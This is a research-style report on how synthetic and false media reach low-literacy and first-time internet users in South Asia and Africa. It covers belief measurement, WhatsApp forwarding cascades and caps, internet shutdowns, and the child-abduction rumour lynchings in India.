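# Synthetic media harms among low-literacy and first-time internet users in South Asia and Africa

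## Who the users are and how studies measure belief

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or substantially altered with generative AI, software that produces new pictures, voices and footage from a written request, a photograph or a short recording. Many people in South Asia and Africa first used the internet on a phone, through a messaging or video app, and many of them read little. False clips tend to reach them from relatives or neighbours, often on a phone that several people share. Common defences such as written warnings and fact-check articles depend on skills or mobile data that they may not have. Most of the harms existed before AI, including mob violence after rumours, vaccine refusal, fraud and sexual blackmail.

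Most of what researchers know about protecting these users comes from trials of ordinary misinformation, meaning false health claims, doctored pictures and made-up news posts. Often nobody has tested whether the results also hold for cloned voices or generated faces.

A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and a voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. In a cheapfake, someone cuts, slows, mislabels or reuses existing footage to mislead people, without using AI. For example, Indian news outlets aired video game clips as real combat during the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025 (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, *Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025). Synthetic media does not have to deceive anyone. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*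 (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), women in Delhi watched a twelve-minute health lesson by a generated presenter who introduced herself as Ganga Devi, an artificial health assistant. The lesson is synthetic media, but it is not a deepfake and does not use a voice clone, because Ganga Devi does not impersonate anyone.

### Three different difficulties

Writers on this subject often conflate low literacy, low digital literacy and being new to the internet. Three invented people illustrate the differences.

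A cleaner in Delhi has owned a phone for ten years. She sends her sister voice notes every evening and knows which relative forwards nonsense, but she cannot read the number on a bus. She has low literacy, which means difficulty reading and writing everyday text in any language. A warning label in Hindi helps her only if the phone reads it aloud.

A shop assistant in Lahore who finished school and reads Urdu newspapers for pleasure can still have low digital literacy, meaning few skills for using devices and checking online information. He may never have looked for a second source for a claim or realized that a stranger can copy a bank's logo. He could read a label on synthetic media but not know what to do next.

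The third person is a sixteen-year-old girl in a Bihar village who reads well and started using the internet last month, on her father's phone. She is a first-time internet user who has not yet seen enough scams to recognise the usual patterns. She will probably learn them with use, but the cleaner will not learn to read by using voice notes for another ten years.

The same person often has all three difficulties, but they don't always occur together. In a sample of 750 social media users in Lahore, which Ali and Qazi (2021) describe in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, a higher share of women than men could read English posts (69% against 57%), but a lower share could connect to WiFi or mobile data (75% against 91%) or use online search (74% against 83%).

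### How many people, and on whose phone

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's population uses the internet in 2026, and 32% of the population in low-income countries (ITU, 2026). The nearest regional figures are a year older. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reports 36% for Africa and 77% for Asia-Pacific, but the Asia-Pacific figure is of little use for South Asia because it includes China and Japan. The 2025 edition put low-income countries at 23%, but the two editions do not show a trend, because ITU revises its earlier estimates every year and much of the increase to 32% is probably revision.

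The best regional source on women is *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. The report is based on more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 low- and middle-income countries, and the GSMA uses modelling to extend the results to whole regions. The figures cover women aged 18 and over.

| | South Asia | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone, 2025 | 76% | 72% |
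| Use mobile internet, 2017 | 17% | 23% |
| Use mobile internet, 2025 | 51% | 35% |
| How much less likely than men to use it, 2025 | 25% | 26% |
| Do not use it, 2025 | 330 million | 226 million |

The share of women in South Asia who use mobile internet tripled in the eight years after 2017. GSMA's percentages and counts of non-users imply that the number of women using it there rose from about 100 million to about 340 million, so roughly seven in ten of them have come online since 2017. In sub-Saharan Africa the number rose from about 60 million to about 120 million, so about half are new users. The number of women there who don't use mobile internet also grew, from 211 million to 226 million, because the population of adult women rose by more than the number of users did.

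Lack of signal explains little of this. Mobile broadband now covers 92% of Africa's population, yet only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to another GSMA study reported by allAfrica (2026). GSMA attributes the gap to the cost of handsets, limited digital skills and a shortage of local content. The difference between that 28% and ITU's 36% does not show how many people use borrowed phones, because the two bodies estimate differently and ITU counts most of North Africa under the Arab States.

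Better evidence on device sharing comes from India. Rani and colleagues cite 958 million active internet users there in 2025, 57% of them rural and 47% women. Among rural Indians who go online on a shared device, 58% are women. The same paper cites the 2019–21 National Family Health Survey, in which 72% of women and 84% of men aged 15 to 49 were literate, and 54% of women in that age group had a phone that they themselves used. Only 33% of these women had ever been online, though that figure is surely out of date. School enrolment is also a poor guide to reading ability. Amar and colleagues quote an annual schools survey in which about half of Indian children in grade five could read a paragraph meant for grade two.

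None of these headline figures covers people who are both online and have low literacy. The evidence on that group comes from small samples, the most detailed of which is from Delhi. Rani and colleagues worked with 434 women from literacy centres in Mangolpuri, a poor district where local staff teach skills such as dialling a number. Three quarters of the women owned a mobile phone. Only 56% could operate one unaided, another 26% needed help, and 17% could not use one at all. When asked whose phone they used, 61% said their own, 16% a husband's and 14% a child's. About 12% did not know whether the phone had internet. Yet 68% used WhatsApp daily and 62% watched YouTube daily.

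### Why voice notes, short video and messaging apps

The last two numbers differ from the others because people can watch videos without reading and send voice notes without typing. The Delhi women made much less use of anything that required composing a message or an open-ended request. Across India, 588 million people watched short videos in 2025, slightly more of them in the countryside than in cities. Indian short-video apps draw most of their audience from small towns and villages, and much of that audience watches clips in regional languages.

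Ease of use matters even to people with some schooling. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 low-paid adults who described themselves as low-literate. Most had moved from television to their phones, where they mainly used Facebook, TikTok and WhatsApp, and YouTube less often. One participant, who found YouTube hard to follow, said, "On TikTok everything seems easy to me."

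ITU estimates that the median price of a basic mobile data package in the least developed countries is 6.1% of average national income per person, against a world median of 1.2% and a widely used affordability target of 2%. People therefore ration data. Traffic per mobile subscription in low-income countries is 3.4 gigabytes a month, about a sixth of the figure in rich countries. An hour of low-quality video uses roughly half a gigabyte, though this varies a good deal, so 3.4 gigabytes allows about seven hours of viewing a month and nothing else. Tight data budgets favour voice notes and short clips over long broadcasts. They also discourage checking, because every search or news site a doubtful person opens uses more data. These limits probably matter more in the poorest African countries than in India, where viewers of home-grown video apps watch for about half an hour a day.

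A woman who borrows her son's phone sees a feed that his viewing has shaped. Other people often watch with her, so researchers cannot assume that users watch in private. She may also hear a clip without seeing who sent it.

Nearly everything on a messaging app comes from somebody the user knows, and the Pakistani interviewees also treated that as a reason to believe it. "If a trusted friend sends something, then you act on it," one told Sohail and colleagues. The interviewees named the big news channels as the proper place to check a story but seldom checked there, and one estimated that it would take 15 to 20 minutes.

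WhatsApp and similar apps also use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company cannot read the text, sound and pictures it carries. Ali and Qazi point out that it may therefore be unable to filter or flag false content directly, as Facebook can on its public feed. Researchers cannot read the messages either. In the Lahore sample, 96% used WhatsApp and 11% used Twitter, so Ali and Qazi had no practical way to watch what people did with false news and had to ask them instead.

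### Discernment and effect sizes

To measure belief by asking, researchers show participants a mix of true and false items and have them rate how accurate each one is. Amar and colleagues had pupils in Bihar rate eight items on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". The items included the false claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 and the true claim that seat belts reduce injuries in a crash.

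Discernment is average belief in the true items minus average belief in the false ones. Someone who rates true items 3.0 and false items 2.0 scores 1.0. Suppose that person takes a lesson on fake news and then rates the true items 2.6 and the false items 1.6. Belief in both has dropped by 0.4, so the person is more sceptical but no more discerning, and the score is still 1.0. A study that asked only about false items would count this as a success. If the true items had stayed at 3.0, the score would have risen to 1.4.

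Mixed cases are common. If the rating for true items slips to 2.8 while the rating for false ones falls to 1.6, discernment rises to 1.2, but belief in accurate news also drops. The Bihar pupils followed roughly this pattern, becoming more discerning but also slightly more doubtful about everything. Amar and colleagues consider that trade-off acceptable because the pupils started out trusting nearly all news, true or false. Readers may judge it differently when the true news is, for example, a flood warning.

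Ali and Qazi show that greater suspicion alone can easily be mistaken for skill at spotting false news. Their main measure was a simpler yes or no on whether each item was true. As a check, they replaced one trained group's answers with random guesses that called 75% of all items fake. The guesses made the group appear to improve at spotting false news by about as much as its real answers did, but they were much less accurate on true news than the answers of people who had had no lesson.

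Studies use different scales, so researchers compare results by converting them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores in a group vary. If untrained people average 1.0 on discernment with an SD of 0.8, a lesson that raises the average to 1.24 produces a gain of 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves a person from the 50th percentile of the untrained group to about the 62nd. A gain of 0.14 SD moves the same person to about the 56th. Both gains are real but too small to make a credulous person careful.

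The standard deviation (SD) depends on the group and the test. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the SD is tiny and a trivial change looks large in SD units. Amar and colleagues warn of this for their true items, which almost all pupils already believed. The size of a gain also depends on which items are counted. Ali and Qazi found a gain of 0.14 SD in recognising false items, but 0.076 SD when true items were included. Rani and colleagues report a 30% reduction in belief, which means that the women who saw Ganga Devi ended 30% of the way from the untreated group's score to complete rejection of the claims, not that three in ten believers changed their minds.

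Written questionnaires don't work for people who read little, so interviewers read the questions aloud. In Lahore, participants looked at a printed screenshot of each post and then heard a recording of it in Urdu. Many respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, out of politeness or uncertainty, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. If a study shows only false items, this bias looks like gullibility. To offset it, Rani and colleagues worded half of their questions so that "yes" was the right answer and half so that it was wrong. A discernment score, which subtracts belief in false items from belief in true ones, has a similar effect. A separate problem is false memory, so Ali and Qazi included invented stories that had never circulated to see how many people would claim to remember them.

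### Who took part

Most of the evidence on what helps comes from trials of training and fact-checking, whose participants differ greatly. The comparison below covers three of the four main samples.

| | Bihar pupils | Lahore social media users | Delhi women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 13,592 | 750 | 434 |
| Schooling | In grades 8 to 12 | Most often finished Grade 12 | Learning basic skills at literacy centres |
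| Phone and internet | 11.5% owned a phone, 19% used the internet | 96% on WhatsApp, 85% used social media unaided | 56% used a phone unaided, 68% on WhatsApp daily |
| What they judged | Health rumours and health facts | Real posts from social media, true and false | Beliefs about women's health |

The Bihar pupils were aged 13 to 18 and lived in 583 villages of India's poorest state. They are a good stand-in for people about to come online, but a weaker one for adults who never learned to read, since all were still in secondary school and had volunteered for a course that ended with a government certificate. Their mothers, who had typically left school between grades 1 and 5, are more like the cleaner in Delhi. Amar and colleagues later questioned about two thousand parents or guardians by telephone.

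Ali and Qazi chose low- and middle-income streets in Lahore to find people with few digital skills, and the people they recruited did have fewer than typical members of online survey panels. But participants spent about three hours a day on social media, and most could search the web, so the study provides evidence about low digital literacy but very little about low literacy. The fieldwork also dates from 2019, before convincing synthetic media was cheap to make.

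The fourth sample, South African Facebook users, comes from a six-month trial of fact-checks by Bowles and colleagues (2025). Anyone with a Facebook account has obtained a device, paid for data and learned to use a feed. This group is therefore probably the least like the cleaner of the four, though it is a reasonable guide to the large number of Africans who are online and can read.

The Delhi women are the closest match to low-literacy users, and theirs is the only one of these trials built around synthetic media. However, the trial used AI video to correct false beliefs. The women watched a generated presenter and then rated ordinary health rumours, and nobody asked them whether a clip was fake. They were also a selected group, since all came from one district and had been willing to attend a literacy centre, and Rani and colleagues kept only those who held at least one false belief at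 the start.

None of these studies recruited people by how recently they had come online, so "first-time user" is nearly always a guess based on poverty, age or place. None of the Bihar, Lahore and Delhi trials studied adult men who read little as a group. The closest group is the 22 men and 8 women whom Sohail and colleagues interviewed, who were factory workers and other low-paid staff. This group could include people with up to twelve years of school, and the interviews, which lasted about twenty minutes, show how people explain their judgments but don't measure how often those judgments are right.

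## How rumours spread through private messaging groups

On WhatsApp, a rumour reaches large numbers of people when users forward it from one group to another. This chain of forwards is called a cascade.

Suppose a trader in a village in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, posts a video in a group for local shopkeepers. It shows a stranger beside a van, and the caption says he steals children. The group has 104 members, the median among 5,953 groups from the state that Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) analysed in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*. Most members ignore the video. One forwards it to her family group and the parents' group at her son's school, and an uncle in the family group forwards it to his colleagues.

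Rumours can move easily between groups because people belong to several at once. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, by Melo, Vieira and colleagues, mapped 5,839 public groups that discussed Indian politics around the 2019 election and linked any two that shared a member. This produced 407,081 links, so each group was linked to about 139 others on average. Some 93% of the groups formed one connected network, in which the average distance between two groups was about three links. Some users belonged to more than 300 groups. Strangers can join these groups through an invitation link, but most WhatsApp groups are private, and the network connecting those is probably sparser.

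The same overlap wastes many forwards, since half the parents' group may have seen the video already.

The origin of a forwarded message is soon lost. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, a guide from a site that follows changes to the app, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward. The counter does not record who made the message or who sent it before. When the video reaches the cleaner in Delhi, she sees only her sister's name above it, and neither her sister nor WhatsApp can tell her who filmed the man.

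Some messages include appeals to pass them on. First Draft's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* reports that during the country's 2018 election, people sent the fact-checking project Comprova 541 identical copies of a text about electoral fraud. The text included a request to forward it to 20 contacts within a minute. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indonesian message that promised two weeks without sickness to people who sent it to at least 13 other groups.

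In the public groups that Melo and colleagues followed, 80% of images posted more than once stopped circulating within two days. In India, more than half of repeat posts came within ten minutes of the image's previous post, though Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to automated posting. A minority of images lasted much longer, and about a fifth of all shares came more than a week after the image first appeared.

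### What people send in these groups

Because WhatsApp is encrypted, researchers either join groups that publish an invitation link or ask members to donate their messages. Public groups cover many subjects, but researchers have mostly chosen to join political ones. Donated messages better reflect everyday use, though donors choose which groups to share.

The Uttar Pradesh data are the largest donated collection described here. Surveyors visited 100 villages and recruited about 3,500 people, with quotas for age, caste and religion but not gender. The donors supplied 5.2 million messages from October 2023 to June 2024, of which 51% were text, 41% images and 8% video. *Images and misinformation in political groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020) covers public political groups in 2018 and 2019, where 41% of messages were text, 35% images and 17% video. The Uttar Pradesh counts do not include voice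 notes, which is unfortunate because voice clones are naturally sent that way.

Few messages are forwarded many times. About three quarters of the Uttar Pradesh messages with a forwarding record had never been forwarded, and about 1.5% had been forwarded at least five times, which is when WhatsApp labels a message "Forwarded many times". *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) found about 1% in both India and Brazil. Even so, 40% of the Uttar Pradesh groups received at least one message forwarded that often.

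A professional fact-checker labelled 2,019 of these viral items and judged 401 of them, about a fifth, to be misinformation. Another 111 were hate speech and 116 were political propaganda. Much of the rest was greetings, entertainment, religious content, news and advertising. Video made up about 87% of both the hate speech and the propaganda, while the misinformation was more evenly split between images and video.

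Garimella and colleagues looked only at viral messages, in three much smaller samples.

| | Village in Jharkhand, India | University students, Indonesia | Adults, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who donated | 31 | 74 | 75 |
| Groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Misinformation | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| Political propaganda | 19% | 4% | 24% |
| Hate speech | 20% | 3% | under 1% |

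The Indian donors were all Hindu men aged 21 to 34, so the figures are weak evidence of what women or Muslims in the same village receive. Caste groups and Hindu nationalist groups made up 13% of the Indian sample but supplied 40% of its viral messages. In all three countries, political material also appeared in groups with no political purpose, and nearly half of the misinformation was video. Group members openly challenged two of the 275 false messages in the three samples.

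In Pakistan, *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) traced one message through 25 groups. Of the pictures, videos and voice notes that went viral there, 30% were religious, 20% political and 11% about health. African groups may well behave in similar ways, but none of these collections covers an African country.

Liu and colleagues also estimated whether harmful messages spread further than others. They could see when a message appeared in each donated group but not how it travelled between groups, so they inferred the likeliest routes from the timing. They then fitted a simple tree in which each group passes the message to *b* others, and this happens *h* times. Misinformation had a *b* of 3.68 and an *h* of 4.86, compared with 2.85 and 4.50 for messages that nobody had labelled. Because these differences compound, the last layer of the tree, *b*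 to the power *h*, has about 560 groups for misinformation and about 110 for unlabelled messages.

The researchers conclude that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones. That comparison overstates the difference because all the harmful messages in it had already been forwarded many times. Compared with harmless messages also labelled as forwarded many times, harmful messages reached a little under twice as many people, and misinformation reached fewer than hate speech and propaganda. The method is also imprecise for short cascades like these, and overstated their depth by 17% to 25% in the researchers' own test on simulated data.

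Message cascades started by people who had not finished high school had almost the same shape as those started by better-educated people. This analysis covered messages of all kinds, not only rumours, and measured schooling rather than literacy, but it gives no evidence that less educated users spread messages further than others.

The origin of false messages is less certain. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of Melo's co-authors, told Poynter (2019) that public political groups form a "backbone" along which misinformation moves quickly into private chats. But *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites work finding that tip lines, chat accounts where people send suspicious messages for checking, often receive an item before researchers see it in large public groups. At least some rumours therefore probably start in private groups.

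### A simple model of growth

The number of chats to which one person can forward a message makes a large difference, and a short calculation shows why. Assume that everyone who forwards a rumour does so once. Then:

new forwarders per forwarder = chats sent to × new readers per chat × share of readers who forward

If the answer is above 1, each round of forwarding is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the rumour dies out. For illustration, the table uses invented figures of 30 new readers per chat, of whom 1% forward the message.

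| Cap on chats | New forwarders per forwarder | Forwarders in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 7,776 |
| 5 | 1.5 | about 8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | almost none |

Cutting the forwarding cap from 20 to 5 greatly slows the rumour, but it still grows. It dies out only with a cap of 1, after reaching about 43 readers on average.

A higher forwarding rate or more new readers per group can undo this. If a message is alarming enough that 4% of readers forward it, a cap of 1 gives 1.2 new forwarders and the rumour grows again. At a 1% forwarding rate, the rumour also grows slightly, with 1.04 new forwarders, if all 104 members of each group are new readers. The cap limits only how many chats a user can choose at a time, so someone who forwards the message to five chats one by one again produces 1.5 new forwarders.

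### WhatsApp's limits since 2018

WhatsApp once let users forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. In July 2018 it began to label forwarded messages, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Fortune*. Later that month, after a series of lynchings in India, the government threatened legal action against the company. WhatsApp then announced a test, described in *More changes to forwarding* (2018), that limited Indian users to five chats and removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos. The limit elsewhere was 20, according to Owen (2019) of the Nieman Lab. In January 2019 WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide.

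WhatsApp introduced the "Forwarded many times" label in 2019. Its double arrow may help people who cannot read the words, but only if they have learned what the arrow means. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited the forwarding of messages with that label to one chat at a time (WhatsApp, 2020). Two years later, it began to stop users from forwarding any already forwarded message to more than one group at a time, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*. Liu and colleagues (2025) still describe the limit as five groups for an ordinary message and one for a message that has been forwarded many times.

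WhatsApp's forward counter measures the length of a forwarding chain, not the number of copies. If one person forwards a video to 200 groups, five at a time, each copy has been forwarded only once, so none gets the double-arrow label. *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Melo, 2022) illustrates a case in which a video passes through more than a dozen groups and only one copy gets the label.

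### The epidemic model

Melo and colleagues tested caps of 5, 20 and 256 groups with a model borrowed from the study of infectious disease, run on the group networks they had mapped in India, Brazil and Indonesia. Each user is susceptible (has not seen the message), exposed (has received it but not shared it) or infected (has shared it). The simulation starts with one randomly chosen sharer, who posts the message to some of their groups, up to the cap. This exposes everyone in those groups, and in each later round every exposed person has a fixed chance of sharing it.

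With all three forwarding caps, the message reached everyone in the connected network within about 60 rounds when the chance of sharing was 10%. Tighter caps made the spread up to ten times slower, and up to a hundred times slower in one comparison with the old limit of 256. Most of the slowdown was in India. Few users in Brazil and Indonesia belonged to more than five groups, so a cap of five restricted few of them. When Melo later added a cap of 1, the spread slowed clearly in every WhatsApp network but did not stop.

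This seems to contradict the branching example, in which a cap of 1 ends the rumour. But the basic simulation, unlike the branching example, assumes that sharers never lose interest and can keep sharing round after round. The message must therefore eventually reach everyone connected to the network, and a cap can only change how soon that happens. So the finding that caps delay a rumour without stopping it is partly built into the model.

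In a second version, the message expires. With a cap of five, a message that circulated for 100 rounds reached more than half of all users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached almost everybody. A delay protects people only if interest fades before the message arrives, or if somebody uses the time to correct it. To estimate how long the delay might be, the researchers replaced rounds with waiting times taken from real images. In the fastest Indian run, the message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks for 80% of users to share it.

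Real rumours probably fall between the two models. People tire of a rumour, but some users post the same thing for days, and political groups contain many such users.

### What happened to real traffic

WhatsApp said forwards fell 25% worldwide after its early limits. Two weeks after the one-chat rule took effect in April 2020, it announced a 70% drop in highly forwarded messages, as reported in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The rule very likely caused the second drop, given how quickly it followed. But both figures count only forwards, and users can share files without forwarding them.

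Anyone who saves a video and sends it as a new message resets its forwarding count to zero. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) used digital fingerprints to match copies of the same file across about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. According to Melo's thesis, 136,924 files carried the "Forwarded many times" label at least once, and people shared those files 1,037,113 times. In 612,855 of those shares (59%), the copy had no such label, so it could go to more chats than a labelled copy and gave the reader no warning.

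Some of those copies must have been made before the chain reached five forwards, and WhatsApp's counter handled them as intended. The 59% is therefore better read as an upper limit on deliberate or accidental resetting.

Organised groups depend even less on the forward button. *From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues, 2025) found widespread coordinated posting in 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, well after forwarding limits came in. According to a summary of the paper, users sent 58.9% of the coordinated messages directly instead of forwarding them.

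The Uttar Pradesh data also date from after the one-chat rule, and they include 74,037 messages that had passed through five or more forwards. No study here compares the reach of similar rumours with and without a cap, which would settle how well caps work. On this evidence, caps probably reduce casual forwarding substantially but do little to stop people who are determined to spread something.

### Shutting off the internet

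A government that finds forwarding limits too weak can block the app or shut down the whole network, which stops people from forwarding messages through it while the block or shutdown lasts. Indian authorities shut down the internet in some areas during the 2018 killings. Indonesia's government blocked WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram after riots that followed its 2019 election.

There is little evidence that internet blackouts work. Sturdee (2018) reported for the news agency AFP, in *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings*, that blackouts, patrols and awareness campaigns had had limited success in India. The report gives a journalist's judgement of these measures together and does not compare places that lost the internet with similar places that kept it.

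Blackouts may do little to stop rumours. If a rumour can reach most of a network in a few hours, as in the fastest Indian simulation, a blackout order that takes a day to arrive comes too late for many people. A short blackout also leaves the video on their phones. About a fifth of image shares in the public groups came after more than a week, so people could start forwarding the video again when the signal returns. Rumours also spread by word of mouth, which a blackout does not stop.

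A blackout harms everyone in the area, including people who never forwarded anything. During the pandemic, WhatsApp was working with more than 20 national health ministries and, by its own account, official bodies had sent hundreds of millions of messages to people who asked for information. Users also talked to doctors and teachers through the app. A blackout stops these messages and conversations along with the rumour, and cuts off any correction when frightened people most need one. Someone who cannot read a newspaper and gets most news by voice note may be left with little except talk in the street.

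### When new versions are cheap to make

None of these studies separated AI-made messages from the rest, so applying their findings to synthetic media is extrapolation. This is easy for forwarding limits, because WhatsApp counts forwards regardless of a message's content. A cap therefore slows the forwarding of a cloned voice exactly as it does a real one.

The forwarding counter tracks each copy of a message separately, so a new version of the same lie starts again at zero, with no label and the looser forwarding limit. People have always been able to make new versions by hand. In Colombia, a false story about escaped convicts who abduct children has circulated since 2016, sometimes in altered forms. With generative AI, altering a story takes almost no effort. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which examined political uses of AI in India and Taiwan, found few deepfakes but found people using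 AI to multiply and localise content. In one case, somebody altered a globally viral AI image to emphasise events of concern to Indian audiences.

In the branching calculation, a cap of 1 means each version reaches about 43 readers before dying out. Someone who posts 1,000 versions in 1,000 groups would reach about 43,000 readers, and hardly any copies would be forwarded enough times to get the label. The cap would still prevent explosive growth, but reach would depend on how many versions the sender posts.

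Resending an old file gets round the counter just as well, so two other effects of AI seem more important. A version in the listener's own dialect, with a local place name, may persuade more people to forward it. In the example, if the share who forward it rises from 1% to 4%, the rumour grows even with a cap of 1. New versions also defeat the digital fingerprints researchers use to match copies. Fingerprinting can match a cropped or compressed video, but a new recording of the same claim in another voice would probably count as a new message. A cascade of many versions could then look like many small, harmless ones.

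A sender still needs members inside the groups, and AI helps less with getting them. In a village family group, where everyone knows everyone, a stranger cannot post 1,000 versions of a rumour. A relative still has to forward it, and the forwarding cap still applies to that relative.

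## What rumours led people to do

Long before generative AI, false messages on phones preceded killings, riots and refusals of medical care. That record is the best guide to what synthetic media might do among the same users. However, none of the rumours or trials described here involved AI-made media, so we can only extrapolate from them.

### The child-abduction killings in India

In 2017 a hoax spread online in eastern India that strangers were sedating and abducting children. Mobs in Jharkhand state killed six men they wrongly accused, according to BSS's *When fake news sparks violence* (2018). Early the next year the rumour began to reach western and southern India.

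As the messages spread, senders kept the theme but rewrote the text or recorded a new voice-over for each state and language. Some attached gruesome pictures that had nothing to do with kidnapping. One widely shared clip, which BBC's *Social media rumours in India* singles out, shows riders on a motorbike snatching a boy from a street. It was a cheapfake, made by simply cutting the ending off a child-safety film from Karachi, Pakistan, in which the riders bring the boy back.

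In June 2018 a crowd in the north-east Indian state of Assam beat Nilotpal Das and Abhijit Nath to death over a rumour that they had taken a boy away in a black SUV. DW's *Social media fuels mob attacks in India* (2018) describes a video of the attack in which Das begs for his life and tells the crowd that he is Assamese too. Police arrested more than 40 people. That summer another crowd killed five men in Rainpada, a village in the western state of Maharashtra.

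Most victims were strangers to the village, and this pattern continued in a later wave of attacks in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that crowds there often targeted wandering holy men and people with mental disabilities. Near the city of Prayagraj, they attacked health workers who had come to spray against mosquitoes.

*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics (LSE) study by Banaji and Bhat, reports that people used WhatsApp or similar apps to spread accusations against people who were then attacked, to gather a crowd quickly and, afterwards, to circulate footage of the violence. The footage could then start a new rumour. An NGO worker in Madhya Pradesh told the researchers that she had seen the same lynching video several times with a different explanation attached.

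### How many people died

The government kept no official tally, according to a *Wired* report republished by the Pulitzer Center, so journalists made their own. The BBC searched English-language news reports and counted only cases it could verify. The data journalists at IndiaSpend also used news reports, and Business Standard published their figures in *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018). A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a slightly higher number, and Banaji and Bhat give one higher still.

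| Source | Period | Deaths | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and officials, in the Pulitzer Center report | Not stated | More than two dozen | Not stated |
| BBC | "Past two years" | At least 31 | Not stated |
| Business Standard | January 2017 to 5 July 2018 | 33 | 69 |
| Lowy Institute | From the start of 2017 | 36 | About 70 |
| Banaji and Bhat | Not stated | Over 40 | Not stated |

The totals cover different periods and are based on different standards of proof. Counts based on English-language news probably miss attacks that only a local paper reported. IndiaSpend's own figures are inconsistent, since its 11 deaths in 2017 and 24 in the first half of 2018 add up to 35, not the 33 it gives as the total. Crowds acting on child-abduction rumours probably killed between 30 and 40 people in about 18 months.

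The death counts describe killings as "linked to WhatsApp", but none shows that a particular message caused a particular killing. The Lowy Institute commentary says that 77% of recent incidents were attributed to fake news, which leaves nearly a quarter with some other origin. Some rumours were also a pretext. In 2020 a mob in Borlai, a village in Madhya Pradesh, killed one man and injured five others over claims of child abduction. *What lynchings sparked by rumours of child lifting tell us* (Vardhan, 2020) reports that the labourers accused of spreading the claims owed the victims money.

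The timing and geography still suggest that the messages mattered. IndiaSpend counted 8 attacks in all of 2017 and 61 in a little over half of 2018. Reporters were probably looking harder by then, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Assam has an old folk tale figure who steals children, which could have primed people there. Yet police in several states told Scroll.in that mobs also formed in western and southern areas whose folklore seems to have no such figure. Crowds there generally used the local word for thief, and their fear seems to have begun with the rumour.

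### Prejudice, impunity and weak digital skills

Many commentators blamed the killings on poor villagers who did not understand their phones. To test that idea, Banaji and Bhat's team spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users in four large states in 2019, through 65 interviews and 16 group discussions. They also interviewed ten experts and examined more than 1,000 messages that participants chose to share.

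One study in India concludes that people spread the misinformation behind mob violence mostly out of prejudice and ideology, rather than ignorance. The users it rates most likely to spread it are often university-educated, run several groups, own good phones and know how to edit video. Most are Hindu men from the upper or middle castes, in cities and small towns. Women with cheap phones, little data and few technical skills are among the least likely, because they rarely forward anything.

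The interviews show why technical skill offers little protection. A group of middle-class women in Mumbai could take screenshots, manage many groups and monitor their daughters' phones. When a man in one of their groups asked why the government had not prevented a suicide bombing in Kashmir, the members threatened him and told him to stop or leave. Members of a discussion group in Ujjain admitted that they had believed nearly everything they were told after that bombing, because doubt seemed unpatriotic.

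Banaji and Bhat also write that politicians rewarded people who attacked Muslims, that some police tolerated caste violence, and that killers walked free even where video of the crime existed. If so, members of a mob had little reason to fear punishment. The Lowy Institute commentary likewise describes the growing acceptance of vigilante violence as more frightening than the rumours, and notes 29 deaths connected with cow protection since 2014.

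This argument fits killings over cows much better than killings over stolen children. Hindus regard the cow as sacred, and mobs mostly accuse Muslims and low-caste Dalits of slaughtering or smuggling cattle. Banaji and Bhat found no clear pattern of caste or religion in the child-abduction attacks. They attribute those rumours to a general mistrust of strangers and strong trust in the sender and the group. Some older users believed whatever a respected person forwarded, while others saw passing on a warning as a civic duty or wanted to be first to share local news.

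The best evidence for the opposing view, that weak digital skills matter, comes from these cases. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, reports that Jharkhand villagers who had never heard of fake news believed the messages, and that the pictures helped to convince them. By contrast, middle-aged men in Bhopal told Banaji and Bhat about a photograph of a beggar holding a well-dressed child that looked like proof of a kidnapping. One of them zoomed in and saw that somebody had edited the child into the picture. Someone who had never learned to zoom, or did not know that pictures can be altered, would have had less reason to doubt it.

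But Jharkhand had suffered real abductions for years, and traffickers had sold some of the abducted girls into forced labour elsewhere. Villagers had reason to be afraid and were also poor at checking rumours, and the report's evidence cannot separate the effects of the two.

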